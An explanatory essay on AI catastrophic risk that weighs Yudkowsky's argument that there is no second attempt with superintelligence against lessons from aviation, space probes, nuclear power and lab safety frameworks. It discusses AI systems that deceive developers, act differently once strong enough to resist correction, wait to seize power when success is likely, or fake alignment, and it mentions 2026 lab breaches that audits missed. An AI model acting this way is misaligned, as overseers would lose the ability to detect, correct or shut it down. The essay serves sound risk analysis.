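Forecasters often call reasoning from base rates, rather than from the details of the case, "the outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, criticised the phrase in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). There is good evidence that forecasters do better when they check how often something has happened in similar situations. But Kokotajlo noticed people using the phrase for many other methods, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts or distrusting any idea that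 sounds strange. Those methods may have merit, but the evidence for base rates doesn't support them. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

Kokotajlo thinks the outside view would work far better for understanding an AGI takeoff if there had been many takeoffs to study. (AGI is AI that matches humans across the board, and a takeoff is its rapid advance beyond them.) The essay opens with someone making the opposite argument, that because nobody has ever seen a takeoff, people can only understand one by taking the outside view.

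The remark "people always panic about new technology, and it always turns out fine" has the faults he describes. It sounds like a base rate but doesn't specify which technologies count, how the speaker found them or what "fine" means. Asbestos did not turn out fine, so the "always" is false. A critic's claim that companies always put profit before safety has the same problem.

### No second attempt

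Pessimists can accept everything hopeful in the three histories and still reject the comparison with AI. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals improved because people could try again after failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think people may not get another chance with a misaligned system more capable than they are. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after, and write: "After, the artificial superintelligence must never try to kill us, because it would succeed."

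Yudkowsky expands the argument in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. "If you screw up everyone is dead and you don't get to try again," he writes. The argument has three steps:

1. Engineers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
2. An AI that is strong enough to do so faces a different situation, and it may recognise this and act differently.
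3. If the lessons from weaker AI turn out to be wrong at that point, nobody will be left to correct them.

He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars. Lending that person ten dollars and getting it back proves little, because a clever thief would also return it.

Yudkowsky's other examples are space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch. NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had fully reproduced. Engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that aimed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further corrections. A lab that plans to retrain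 or switch off a misbehaving model is also relying on a means of correction that could fail.

The argument doesn't imply that the problem can't be solved. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't calling any of the difficulties impossible for people who had a hundred years and unlimited retries. The history of early aviation shows roughly those conditions, which AI developers will lack if he is right.

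None of the three industries has stopped having failures. The fall in the risk of flying is a triumph when the worst accident kills hundreds of people, but a falling rate might not be enough if one failure could kill everyone. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that there would be many dangerous attempts, and that the risk would have to shrink quickly from each to the next. Suppose the risk is 1 in 2 on the first attempt, 1 in 3 on the second, 1 in 4 on the third, and so on. The chance of getting through 99 attempts is then only 1 percent. If the risks are instead 1 in 4, 1 in 9, 1 in 16, and so on, the chance stays above 50 percent however many attempts there are.

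### Whether lessons carry over

The usual answer is that developers can learn from weaker systems first. Another commenter under the essay collects several versions of this answer. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, expects to learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers might catch AI systems in failed attempts to take over.

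Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from weaker AI. His defenders in the comments say that the dispute is about whether people can learn enough, and that critics keep arguing against a claim he hasn't made. Others reply that he has often blurred the two claims himself. One critic adds that the essay gives no way to estimate how much of what people learn from weaker AI would apply to stronger AI. The histories of probes and wars show that lessons can fail to transfer, but they don't show how often this will happen with AI.

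Several commenters question whether a failure would have to be fatal. A badly aligned model might cheat at its tasks or behave erratically without trying to seize power, in which case people could fix it. An AI that did try to seize power might also get only one attempt, and it could fail. Both sides in a war have a single chance, and one of them usually wins. But an AI could wait until it was likely to succeed, and people who had stopped one takeover would still have to stop the next. Researchers who study a model's internal workings might keep a failure from being fatal by spotting the danger early.

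The incidents of 2026 are the best real examples of failures that people could learn from, and the evidence that people did learn from them is mixed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its controls, which is how learning from survivable accidents is supposed to work. But the company had not responded well enough to three earlier warnings.

Anthropic's breaches are more relevant to whether lessons transfer, because its audits before release had revealed no sign of behaviour this serious. The Comet's fatigue tests and the polio vaccine trial were similarly poor guides to the products that went on sale. In all three cases, people found what the tests had missed after the damage was done, and could still correct it. These cases show that tests can miss serious problems even in systems far too weak to prevent a correction, but they don't show how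 well people would do against a system strong enough to resist one.

### Lab frameworks beside nuclear and petroleum practice

If there may be no second attempt, a lab needs to manage risks it hasn't yet seen. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield, where one has to avoid the mines one can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid stepping on the ones that remain hidden. Their 2025 review, which MIRI published as their view rather than the institute's, found that most of the five lab frameworks dealt mainly with known risks.

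Older industries provide a contrast. Petroleum companies often separate "known" risks, which they have documented and either accepted or planned for, from "unknown" ones. Investigators use accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones. Nuclear operators need a deep understanding of how a reactor works and enough backup systems to survive several unprecedented failures at once. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of a catastrophe and the level of risk at which it would stop.

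The frameworks had gaps by these standards:

- Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough.
- OpenAI allowed itself to continue developing models that it still rated as a "high" risk after adding safeguards.
- Google DeepMind wrote that its response to a warning "may" include putting development on hold.
- Meta considered only catastrophes for which it could identify a causal path.
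- xAI admitted that its plans for a loss of control were unfinished.

Collman and colleagues also praise some of the labs' work, such as DeepMind's inclusion of a section on AI that pretends to be aligned. Their main complaint is that the frameworks assume there is no danger when a test finds none, without adequately allowing for abilities the test missed. The labs have since revised several of these documents, so the details may no longer hold.

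The comparison is with mature industries, so the labs look worse than they would beside young ones. Nuclear power had been generating electricity in America for 18 years when the *Reactor Safety Study* appeared. Collman and colleagues concede that a new industry usually needs decades of trial and error to manage risk well, and that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt. But they argue that society could tolerate that delay because no car crash could end civilisation.

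They want the labs to publish estimates of the total risk, even if these are partly guesses. The older industries' experience only partly supports this. A published estimate gives outsiders something to check, but it can be badly wrong. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some of its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

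### Typical and adequate

A lab can be typical of a young industry and still not be careful enough for the danger involved. Massengill, which sold the poisonous elixir of 1937, may have been fairly typical of its time, but it took too little care to keep its medicine from killing people.

Comparing AI labs with young industries is a fair way to judge whether the people running a lab are unusually reckless. It helps little in deciding whether anyone should be building the product with only that much care, which depends on how bad a failure could be. Someone who thinks the worst AI accident would resemble a bad drug or a reactor meltdown can reasonably give the labs some of the time that earlier industries had. That would still mean accepting many deaths along the way, as earlier generations did, often without being asked.

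Someone who thinks an AI failure could kill everyone needs a far stricter standard. In 1930 a 500-mile trip by airliner carried about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and people still bought tickets. The same risk of killing all eight billion people on Earth would mean an average of 800,000 deaths each time someone took that risk. Even at the risk of a modern flight, about 1 in 13.7 million, the average would be nearly 600 deaths.
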